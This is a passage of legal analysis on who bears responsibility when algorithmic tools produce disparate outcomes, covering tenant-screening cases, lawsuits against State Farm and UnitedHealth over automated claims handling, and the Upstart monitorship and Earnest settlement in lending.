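The comparison fits SafeRent better than CrimSAFE. An insurer turns people down by its own criteria, and SafeRent scored applicants by its own formula, whereas CrimSAFE applied criteria the landlord had chosen. CoreLogic designed the categories, though, and some were crude. According to Smith and colleagues, certain traffic accidents were in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord that wanted to exclude vandals also had to exclude some drivers. If those categories had produced a racial gap, CoreLogic would have been a more direct cause of it. But Mikhail's charge was for shoplifting, so this flaw could not explain why he was refused.

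Menashi wrote that WinnResidential's own choices "led to the initial denial of housing to Mikhail". He did not decide whether those choices were lawful, writing that "even assuming" the landlord's policies had an illegal disparate impact, they did not come from CoreLogic. WinnResidential was not a defendant. It and the building had settled with Arroyo in 2017 for $50,000 and agreed to train their staff in fair housing, but her complaint to the state had asked them to make an exception for her son's disability. No court examined whether the landlord's criminal-record settings excluded Hispanic applicants without good reason.

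### Whether landlord and vendor can blame each other

The two results are compatible. Kelley was judging allegations, while Bryant was judging evidence. Kelley also noted that the Connecticut case involved a different product, and this difference matters more. CrimSAFE searched for records that met a rule the landlord had written. SafeRent wrote the rule behind its score, and the landlord chose only how strictly to apply it. Judge Lin made much the same distinction in Mobley with her spreadsheet example.

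It is less clear how SafeRent would have fared under the Second Circuit's test. Metropolitan set its minimum score after SafeRent had supplied the tool, and the court treated such settings as the landlord's decisions. But a landlord that follows a secret formula and allows no appeals looks much more like a conduit than WinnResidential did. The ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts, which is in another circuit.

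Clearing the vendor suggests that the landlord is responsible. If CoreLogic was not the cause because WinnResidential made the important decisions, WinnResidential can hardly claim that CoreLogic made them. Its statement that it trusted its vendor would not excuse it either, since under Griggs a company is responsible for the selection methods it uses. But a tenant would still have to prove that those methods produced a disparity, and the landlord could try to justify them.

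Proving a disparity may be the harder part. In 2018 WinnResidential's settings flagged 762 applicants, or 2.2% of the total, which implies that about 35,000 people applied. That many applications could reveal a racial gap if someone added each applicant's race to the data. A landlord with 100 applicants a year and the same settings would flag about two, too few to show anything. As in Mobley, the pattern may show only across all the vendor's customers, but under the Second Circuit's ruling the vendor can avoid liability if those customers make the decisions. In that case, the small landlord would also avoid liability because nobody could prove a pattern, even if neither it nor the vendor had a good reason for the rule.

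The ruling also limited who can bring such a case. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, had sued over CrimSAFE's effect on Black and Hispanic applicants. The Second Circuit dismissed its claim under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, which held that an organization cannot sue merely because it spent money opposing a practice. That left only Arroyo's claim about Hispanic applicants.

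Courts can allow claims against both the vendor and the landlord, as Kelley did. This makes sense when the vendor writes the formula and the landlord uses its results to refuse applicants. The vendor knows what is in the formula and can change it, and the landlord can lower its cutoff, hear appeals or stop using the score.

### When nobody reviews the result

The Second Circuit relied partly on a review that did not happen before WinnResidential turned Mikhail down. CoreLogic told landlords to check the records, but the manager who refused him could not see them because WinnResidential had turned off her access. It was fair to blame WinnResidential for this. But if an on-screen instruction to verify the result is enough to protect a vendor, every vendor will add one, whether or not anyone follows it.

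Smith and colleagues suggested a better test, which is how often the landlord departs from the software's recommendations. Chang proposes something similar for hiring tools. WinnResidential's review would have mattered a great deal if it had accepted 300 of the 762 people CrimSAFE flagged in 2018, but if it had accepted only three, the flag would effectively have been the decision.

Even a genuine review can leave a disparity in place. Suppose a screen flags 400 of 10,000 Hispanic applicants and 200 of 10,000 white applicants, and reviewers clear half of those flagged in each group. The landlord then refuses 200 Hispanic applicants and 100 white applicants. Hispanic applicants are still twice as likely to be refused, and the difference still comes from the screen. The pass rates, 98% and 99%, easily meet the four-fifths benchmark, even though the gap between them is 5.8 standard errors.

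If a landlord lets the software score applicants, apply the cutoff and send the refusals, no human decision comes between the vendor's formula and the refusal. The refusal is much closer to the first step after the vendor's conduct, which should weaken the vendor's defense. The landlord's defense should not become stronger, because the landlord still chose the score, set the minimum and decided that nobody would check the results. If an AI agent also chose the criteria and the cutoff, the landlord's main decision would be to use the agent and keep using it, so a court would have to judge that decision.

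How harshly to judge a landlord should depend on what it could have done. A small landlord cannot inspect a secret formula, but it can ask the vendor for evidence that the score predicts missed rent among tenants with vouchers, and refuse to buy the product if the vendor has none. It can also let applicants appeal, as the landlord that eventually accepted Monica Douglas did.

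## State Farm and UnitedHealth: insurers sued over automated claims handling

In the tenant-screening cases, the vendor and the landlord could each blame the other. An insurer has less room to do that because it uses the software, handles the claim, and owes the customer the money. Policyholders have sued State Farm in Illinois, saying that automated fraud checks slowed claims from Black homeowners. Others have sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, saying that software replaced doctors in deciding when to stop paying for nursing care. Neither case has reached trial.

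### Slower claims for Black homeowners

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) recounts allegations by two Black State Farm policyholders, which Judge Virginia Kendall assumed were true. On March 6, 2022, a storm tore the roof membrane off Riian Wynn's townhouse in Evanston, Illinois, and damaged the neighboring homes. Wynn and a white neighbor who also had a State Farm policy filed claims that day. Wynn's claim took more than eight months, about three months longer than her neighbor's, and at least 50 interactions with State Farm's staff. She says State Farm also covered less of her repairs. Jacqueline Huskey waited almost four months after a hailstorm for a decision, and State Farm then paid only for damage inside the house.

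An insurer may lawfully ask for another estimate or take an extra month, and one neighbor whose claim went more smoothly is weak evidence of discrimination. Huskey and Wynn therefore rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 Midwesterners with State Farm homeowners policies. State Farm had processed 39% of white customers' claims within a month, compared with 30% of Black customers' claims. It had asked 46% of white customers and 64% of Black customers for more paperwork. Of white customers, 49% had dealt with its staff three or more times, compared with 58% of Black customers. The complaint put the probability that chance produced these gaps at under 5%, under 1% and under 10%, respectively.

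Kendall called all three gaps statistically significant, but the last one misses the usual 5% cutoff. If the sample had been half Black and half white, chance would have produced a nine-point gap in interactions only about 1% of the time, so the weaker result suggests that one group was much smaller. Kendall also noted that the complaint did not say whether the survey had controlled for anything besides race. If Black customers more often claimed for leaking roofs, which may need more documents than broken windows, something other than discrimination would explain some of the gap. She was right to leave that question for later, because only State Farm has the records that could settle it.

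The plaintiffs blame algorithmic tools, some from outside vendors, that they say State Farm has used since at least 2018 to predict which claims are fraudulent and decide whether to pay at once or look further. They also say that such tools can reinforce their own mistakes. Suppose Black and white customers each file 1,000 claims, 2% of each group's claims are fraudulent, and a tool sends investigators 200 claims from Black customers but only 100 from white customers. If the tool is no better than chance at spotting fraud, investigators will find about four fraudulent claims from Black customers and two from white customers. A model that learns from those results, without adjusting for how many claims investigators checked in each group, will treat Black customers as twice as likely to commit fraud.

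### The decision to automate as the challenged policy

On September 11, 2023, Kendall dismissed most of the suit but let its central claim proceed. The Fair Housing Act forbids racial discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. An appeals court had already held that refusing to sell homeowners insurance could violate the act, because lenders require that insurance. Kendall extended this reasoning to claims handling, which the appeals court had not considered.

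The other claims failed for reasons unrelated to the software. Neither woman had shown that State Farm's delays forced her to move out, so the company had not made a home "unavailable". Insurance also did not count as "financial assistance". The appeals court had compared it to a loaf of bread bought at full price, which is not food assistance. Huskey also lost her request for an order changing State Farm's practices because she was no longer a customer.

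State Farm also objected more broadly under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops most federal statutes from interfering with state regulation of insurance. Kendall saw no conflict, since Illinois also forbids insurers to discriminate by race. But she said State Farm could raise the objection again if the case came to depend on whether its practices were actuarially sound, meaning justified by real differences in risk. That could easily happen, because State Farm says it will defend its practices as serving a business need, and a fraud score is a prediction of risk.

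A housing plaintiff must point to a policy that caused the disparity. Kendall accepted "State Farm's decision to use algorithmic decision-making tools to automate claims-processing" as that policy. The choice to automate at all is a broader policy than the diploma rule and two tests challenged in *Griggs*. The ruling comes very close to treating deployment as the responsible act, but only in deciding that the case could go ahead. The plaintiffs linked the tools to the delays largely through general allegations that fraud-detection algorithms are prone to bias. To win, they will have to show that a tool State Farm actually used produced the disparity, and that its human adjusters did not.

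The plaintiffs have yet to establish which tools those are. In February 2024 Sunil Harjani, the magistrate judge then supervising the evidence, wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left data on the whole class of customers to a second phase, according to the order reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed seven outside companies, including the software vendors Salesforce and Duck Creek. In January 2025 another magistrate judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, refused most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence and granted State Farm a protective order, which he left open to challenge, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois'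 *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025).

Looking for the tools first avoids an expensive search through customer records if no relevant tools turn up. But the plaintiffs must then look for a cause before they can measure the pattern. In Mobley's case the tool is known and the applicants' data is missing, while Huskey and Wynn began without either. If they get the data, comparing claims from before and after State Farm adopted each tool would help separate the software's effect from that of the staff.

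According to the Clearinghouse, the parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and its record lists no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The proposed class covers Black policyholders in certain states who had to send extra paperwork, dealt with claims staff three or more times, or waited more than a month. In the survey, 64 of every 100 Black customers had to send extra paperwork, compared with the 46 expected at the white rate. The disparity therefore accounts for about 18 of the 64, but nobody can identify which 18. The same problem arose with the 880 rejected women, since nobody could tell which of them would have passed a fair screen.

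### UnitedHealth's promise about who decides

The Minnesota case concerns payments for post-acute care, which patients need after leaving the hospital, rather than differences between groups. The payments come from Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that older Americans can choose in place of the government's own Medicare coverage. naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought, built a tool called nH Predict that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

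The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimates in place of doctors' judgment. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed much of the suit in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The dismissed claims included negligence and unfair insurance practices (Hilton, *Minnesota judge*, 2025). Several of the state-law claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

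These claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made claim decisions, and did not mention AI. Tunheim wrote that whether the company kept to that description was a matter of "basic contract principles", as quoted in Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

A court can examine UnitedHealth's choice to use the tool without retrying each denial, because whether the company kept its promise depends on how it made its decisions. Suppose software cut off two patients on day 19, only one of whom was ready to go home. If the contract promised that a physician would decide and none did, UnitedHealth broke its promise to both, even though one denial was medically correct. Deciding whether Lokken needed a twentieth day of rehabilitation, by contrast, would require the court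 to study his medical records and apply Medicare's coverage rules, and then do the same for every other patient.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It has objected to requests for evidence about the tool's development because, it says, they rest on the "faulty premise" that it does. A doctor may well have signed each refusal, in which case the dispute will be over what counts as a doctor's decision. Potter reports that a separate suit accuses Cigna of using software that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. A doctor who approves denials at that speed can hardly have considered each claim.

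For UnitedHealth, the best evidence would be how often its doctors departed from nH Predict's estimates and what happened to staff who did. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their projected length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could have extended some stays and shortened others, but they would have had little freedom to decide that the estimates were too low overall.

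The contract route is weak because the insurer writes the contract. Tunheim later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of the coverage documents' terms, so using nH Predict is wrongful under those claims only because UnitedHealth had promised members something else. If the company told future members that software might decide their claims, it could keep using the tool in the same way without breaking a promise to them. It would at least have to tell them, though, and some might choose another plan. Rejected job applicants and tenants usually have no contract with the deployer, so they can't use this route.

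### Evidence of the choice, and the price of a broken promise

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the named plaintiffs and the question of whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. The court refused because the facts about them were too closely tied to those about everyone else. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), later issued by a magistrate judge on March 9, lists what the company must produce. This includes documents on nH Predict's goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, the savings UnitedHealth expected on post-acute care, the performance reviews of staff who recommended when care should end, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. The company does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules.

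The claim against UnitedHealth concerns the company's own conduct in using the model, so its emails and staff targets may matter more than the model's code. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff usually needs access to the model to show what caused the disparity.

The magistrate judge also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company could have changed other things in those years. If denials rose just as fast at inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict, the tool is probably not the main cause. But the court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on UnitedHealth's policies at those facilities, finding no evidence that they were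 relevant to the contract claims.

It is harder to calculate what the broken promise cost members than to prove that it was broken. Some families paid up to $70,000 for care, but to recover that money they may have to prove that UnitedHealth should have covered it, which would raise the medical questions the contract claim avoids. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they had been promised. If review by doctors made a plan worth $10 a month more, each member would have lost $10 a month, whether or not UnitedHealth ever denied them coverage.

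UnitedHealth replies that regulators approve its rates, so it wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars courts from awarding damages that would effectively change an approved rate. UnitedHealth Group asked to add this defense on August 10, 2026, in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). When the plaintiffs objected that month that the request was more than a year too late, expert reports and the request to certify a class were still to come. UnitedHealth filed a new answer to their complaint on September 4. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), it had also kept open its arguments that Medicare law overrides even the contract claims, that the plaintiffs should have finished the official appeals process first, and that they sued the wrong party.

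### What the 90% figure proves

The plaintiffs are the source of the claim, often repeated in press and social media accounts of the case, that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff allege that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate" and that only "roughly 0.2%" of policyholders appeal denied claims. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The figure therefore leaves out almost all denials, because very few policyholders appealed.

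If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and win 90% of those appeals, 180 of the 200 appealed denials are reversed. That proves 180 errors, assuming each denial was wrong when UnitedHealth made it and wasn't reversed because the patient later sent in better records. The appeals don't show whether the other 99,800 denials were correct, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

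The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 denials were wrong, and 180 of those patients appealed, along with 20 of the 95,000 whom UnitedHealth rightly refused. That would produce the complaint's figures with a true error rate of 5%. So would 60,000 wrong denials, if still only 180 of those patients and 20 of the others appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 90%. But some of the worst mistakes may involve patients who were too ill to appeal and had no family to do it for them.

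Reversal rates are high across Medicare Advantage, not only for nH Predict. Potter notes that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers or reviewers reversed nearly 10% of all denials. That minimum is far more informative than 0.18% because many more people appealed, even though they won less often. The gap between appeal rates of 0.2% and 12% also needs explaining. Ending a nursing stay differs from refusing a request in advance, but a sixtyfold gap may mean that the two figures count different things.

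Finding the real error rate would require a random sample of all nH Predict denials, appealed or not. Independent physicians would review each patient's full record as it stood on the day of the denial and apply Medicare's coverage rules, without knowing what the tool had estimated or whether the patient had appealed. If they reviewed 400 denials and found 60 wrong, the estimate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That would mean between 11,500 and 18,500 wrongful denials per 100,000.

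To judge the decision to adopt the tool, the reviewers would also need a sample from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, and would need to measure errors as a share of all claims as well as of denials. Suppose the company denied 100 of every 1,000 claims before the change and 200 afterward, and 15% of the denials were wrong in both periods. The error rate among denials would be unchanged, but wrongful denials would have doubled from 15 to 30 per 1,000 claims.

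The surviving claims do not require any of this, because UnitedHealth could have broken its promise whether or not the tool was accurate. The case could be decided without anyone learning how often nH Predict led to a wrongful denial. UnitedHealth holds the records and could find out. If nine in ten appeals succeed, it has good reason to check the denials that nobody appealed.

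## Upstart and Earnest: testing the business-necessity defense in lending

The policyholders suing State Farm and UnitedHealth are still trying to get evidence about the companies' software. Upstart, an online lending company, let outsiders examine its model for three years. Their reports show in unusual detail how a company can defend a model that approves one group less often than another. The Massachusetts attorney general said that Earnest, a student lender, never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle.

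Both matters concern the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which has forbidden lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status since 1974 and by race, age and other characteristics since 1976. Federal regulators read it to cover disparate impact for almost fifty years, but abandoned that reading in 2026. The question of what justifies using a predictive model with a disparate impact still arises in mortgage lending, in employment and under state law.

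### Whether accuracy is enough

A lender usually defends a credit model by showing that it predicts who will repay. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains that a model often counts as serving a valid business need if it predicts a relevant outcome, provided its inputs do not work merely by standing in for race or another protected characteristic. This is easier for lenders to show than it was for Albemarle's paper mill, because repayment is a clear outcome and the mill had only supervisors' vague rankings to predict.

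What the model predicts still matters. Upstart's model estimates the risk of default and the chance that a borrower will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Both affect profit, but only the first concerns whether an applicant can handle the debt. According to Relman Colfax, the law has not settled which business interests count, and some people argue for a narrow definition.

Accuracy figures also leave out everyone the lender refused. Suppose a lender turns down 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 3,600 of those it turned down would have repaid. None of those 3,600 appears in its repayment records, so the model can look very accurate while rejecting thousands of good borrowers.

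The business-necessity defense can fail even when a model predicts the right outcome well, if a less discriminatory alternative exists. The hardest part of the defense is determining how accurate that alternative must be.

### Two models, several legal standards

Suppose a lender can choose between two models. With model A, 5.0% of borrowers default, and the lender approves Black applicants at 0.70 times the rate of white applicants. With model B, the default rate is 5.1% and the approval ratio is 0.85. On 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, A leads to 500 defaults and B to 510. Even if the ten extra borrowers repaid nothing, the lender would lose only $100,000 more with B, on $100 million lent.

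If 10,000 Black and 10,000 white people applied, and the lender made 10,000 loans either way, B would give loans to about 480 more Black applicants and 480 fewer white applicants. The cost would be about $210 for each additional Black borrower.

Under the strictest standard, an alternative must do at least as well as the original on the lender's own measure, and B does not. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase from Wards Cove. That could mean identical results, although at least one court has read it to mean comparable ones. The Justice Department's Title VII opinion would be even more favorable to the lender, because it lets the defendant win if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

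The test in the official commentary on ECOA's rules used to be whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Federal bank examiners looked for an alternative that was "approximately equally effective". B would probably meet both tests, since the extra loss is at most 0.1% of the money lent. The lender could reply that the loss is better compared with its profit. If it expected to earn $1 million on these loans, B could cost it a tenth of that.

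The housing department's 2013 rule, which was in force when Relman Colfax compared these standards in 2022, was easier on plaintiffs. The test was whether another practice "could serve" the defendant's interests, and a federal court in New York held that the alternative did not have to be equally effective. B would pass comfortably, and a model with a 5.5% default rate might too.

If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, the lender can keep A unless it chose A because of race. Keeping A might even be safer, because choosing B to narrow a racial gap exposes the lender to the equal-protection objection.

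The lender would also have to show that A really is more accurate. In two separate samples of 10,000 loans, a difference between 5.0% and 5.1% is only about a third of a standard error, so chance could easily explain it. A gap that small would become statistically significant only with about 370,000 loans in each sample. Testing both models on the same borrowers can detect a small difference with far less data, and this became central to Upstart's dispute with its monitor.

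### How to search for an alternative

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, but the lender has the model and data needed to find one. The simplest method is to drop an input or change its weight, retrain the model, and again measure its accuracy and the gap between groups. A computer can repeat this for thousands of combinations.

Developers can also train the model to reduce the gap. Training normally minimizes prediction error. A fairness term adds a penalty for disparity, so training minimizes error + λ × gap, where the developer chooses the weight λ.

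As a rough illustration, let the error be the default rate in percentage points, and let the gap be 1 minus the approval ratio. Model A then scores 5.0 + 0.30λ and model B scores 5.1 + 0.15λ. A lower score is better, so B is the better model once λ is above about 0.67. Whoever sets λ at the company decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

In adversarial debiasing, a related technique, a second model analyzes disparities in the first model's results and helps correct them during training. The finished model does not need an applicant's race as an input, but its developers need actual or estimated race data to train it this way.

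A third method is to train many models and, among those that are about equally accurate, choose the one with the smallest gap. This relies on model multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models for the same task. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* cites the claim that nearly every prediction task has such models, and concludes that developers can often replace a discriminatory model with a fairer one.

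Such models can exist because two models may make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose each wrongly rejects 100 of 2,000 applicants and wrongly approves another 100. If one wrongly rejects 70 Black and 30 white applicants, and the other wrongly rejects 50 of each, they are equally accurate overall, but the second is fairer to Black applicants.

A particular lender cannot learn from the general claim how many such models its data allows, or how much they would narrow the gap. Relman Colfax found many candidates for Upstart but ruled out most because they lost too much accuracy or did not improve approval ratios enough. In the monitor's experience, some loss of accuracy is common. A lender has usually tuned its existing model for one accuracy measure, so most changes make it do worse on that measure.

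A developer who searches through many models can also mistake luck for fairness. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models that all have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and tests each on a separate sample in which the measured ratio typically varies by 0.02. The best one will seem to have a ratio of about 0.86, even though it is no fairer than the rest. The developer needs to test that model again on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

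### The Upstart monitorship

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, criticized Upstart for using information about applicants' education. It estimated that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor its model.

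Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that these colleges had the same average as the rest. For example, if graduates earned an average of $50,000 at these colleges and $60,000 at the rest, one of these colleges at $55,000 would count the same as another college at $66,000, because each is 10% above the average for its type.

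Banks and investors fund the loans on Upstart's platform and apply some of their own criteria, so Upstart is a vendor as well as the company running the model. Relman Colfax therefore measured gaps among people whom at least one partner bank could have accepted if the model approved them, so that it could generally attribute those gaps to Upstart's model rather than the banks' rules.

The monitor investigated an approval gap if it was statistically significant and the ratio of the groups' approval rates was below 0.90, a stricter benchmark than the four-fifths rule. Model B in the example had a ratio of 0.85, so it would have required a further search. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary, and investigated results above 0.30. If Black borrowers paid 2 percentage points more on average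 and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 0.25, too small to investigate.

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in data from both 2021 and early 2022. No other group tested fell below that level, and no difference in interest rates exceeded the threshold. The monitor also found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But its method could not check whether the model had combined several individually harmless inputs into a proxy, which a machine learning model can do without anyone intending it.

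The monitor assumed that Upstart could prove business necessity and went straight to looking for alternatives. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, whose formula is confidential. It then compared two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4, with the existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | Improved | At least 0.90 |
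| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so either alternative would have increased its revenue while reducing its partners' profits. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, but the monitor knew they were not. All three models predicted more defaults than occurred in the loans the monitor checked, and Model 4 overestimated them the least.

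Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the same method for future versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The monitor based its case for Model 2 on the uncertainty in any accuracy score. Its team divided past loans into five groups, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated the process until it had used every group as the test. The average error score had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model whose score might easily turn out 10 points worse than expected, it could hardly object to an alternative that was 4.8 points worse.

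Upstart compares two models by testing both on the same groups of loans and measuring the difference on each group. This is better than comparing only their average errors, which can hide a consistent difference. Suppose one model's error scores on five groups are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and another's are 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The second model is 5 points worse on every group, but its average is still within one standard error (about 7 points) of the first's.

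That doesn't settle the legal question, because a difference can be consistent and still be too small to matter. The monitor was right about this, but its range is a poor measure of whether a difference matters, because the range narrows as the amount of test data grows. The monitor calculated that using 15 test groups instead of five would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5. Under this approach, a lender with little data would have to accept a large loss of accuracy, while a lender with plenty of data could refuse a small one, even if the two losses cost the same amount of money.

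A better guide is how the lender treats similar differences when fairness is not at issue. According to the monitor, some lenders keep using a model until a standard accuracy measure falls by more than 5%, and they would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer model over a smaller drop. This test favors Upstart. It typically replaces its model for an average gain of just one point if the gain is statistically significant, so a loss of 4.8 points matters to it.

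Two of the monitor's other findings favor Model 2. In a separate experiment on older loans, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from their training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The team had used data from those later loans to decide which inputs to remove, so the test was not fully independent. Model 2 also predicted default about as well as the existing model, which suggests that it was worse mainly at predicting early repayment. Upstart would have little reason to reject Model 2 if a court accepted only default risk as a business need, but the 3.6% estimate would give it a serious argument if the court accepted profit.

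The monitor, Relman Colfax, said that the drop in accuracy "might be" too small to be meaningful. The Leadership Conference describes this finding less cautiously, writing that the monitor assessed the drop as "so small as to not be meaningful". The monitor's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), acknowledges that a court could instead require an alternative to match the existing model's accuracy.

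Upstart refused to adopt the monitor's accuracy standard, and the two sides never agreed on another. The monitor warned that a lender requiring a fairer model to be equally accurate would rarely if ever adopt one, no matter how elaborate its testing. Upstart says its own approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It tests for disparate impact before every update and searches for alternatives when a group's ratio is below 0.90. To reduce disparate impact, it planned to use adversarial debiasing only when the ratio was below 0.80, citing the cost, and older methods when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor thought Upstart should use adversarial debiasing in both cases if it worked.

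### The Earnest settlement

Earnest settled with Massachusetts in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often borrowers from each college default. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. Two people with the same income, debts and payment history could get different scores because borrowers from one person's college had defaulted more often. The rate may still help predict default, since colleges differ in ways that affect graduates' earnings. But a lender that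 already knows an applicant's income and payment record may gain little from it. The settlement includes no approval rates and no estimate of how much the rate improved the model's accuracy, so it does not show whether Earnest could have justified using the rate.

The state also challenged a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and did not have a green card. Until June 2023, Earnest applied this rule before assessing whether the applicant could repay. For this rule, the state alleged only a "risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin, which is less than a disparate-impact plaintiff normally has to prove.

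The state also alleged that, until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations without a written policy on when to do so. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state said Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce such decisions. Like a hiring screen trained on past hires, such a model may just repeat the old judgments.

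The allegation most relevant to deployers is that Earnest used its models "without taking reasonable measures to mitigate fair lending risks". According to the state, Earnest had not tested the models, or particular inputs, for disparate impact. Its own policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate. The state called these failures unfair or deceptive in themselves under its consumer protection law, Chapter 93A. This is a strong form of the conduct reading of the responsible act, because a company could be liable for deploying a model carelessly even if nobody had measured the harm. No court has ruled on the theory in this case, and settling for $2.5 million may have cost Earnest less than litigating.

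Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, college rankings and the green-card rule. It must test its lending models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It has to keep an inventory of its models, their training data and their test results, and appoint a team to oversee them. It must also report to the attorney general after a full compliance review, and then annually for three years.

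The state had alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons because its staff chose from a menu that omitted some factors the model used. Earnest must now use interpretable models and make sure it can check each reason it gives. The settlement requires Earnest to modify its models where necessary to comply with the law, but does not specify how much accuracy it must give up for a fairer model, which is the question that divided Upstart and its monitor.

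### Credit law after the 2026 changes

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a final rule published on April 22, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), and declared that the act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on July 21. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact when it examined lenders and enforced the law.

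The Justice Department reached the same conclusion on June 12, in an opinion for the Federal Trade Commission. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) relies mainly on the statute's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act largely because the act's section on sales and rentals makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA forbids lenders to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" race or another protected characteristic, and has no similar phrase about consequences.

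This argument is stronger than the department's case against disparate impact in employment, where Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. But one weakness is that Inclusive Communities also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on real estate loans, whose wording is close to ECOA's. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Court treated that section as an extension of a neighboring one, which does refer to consequences.

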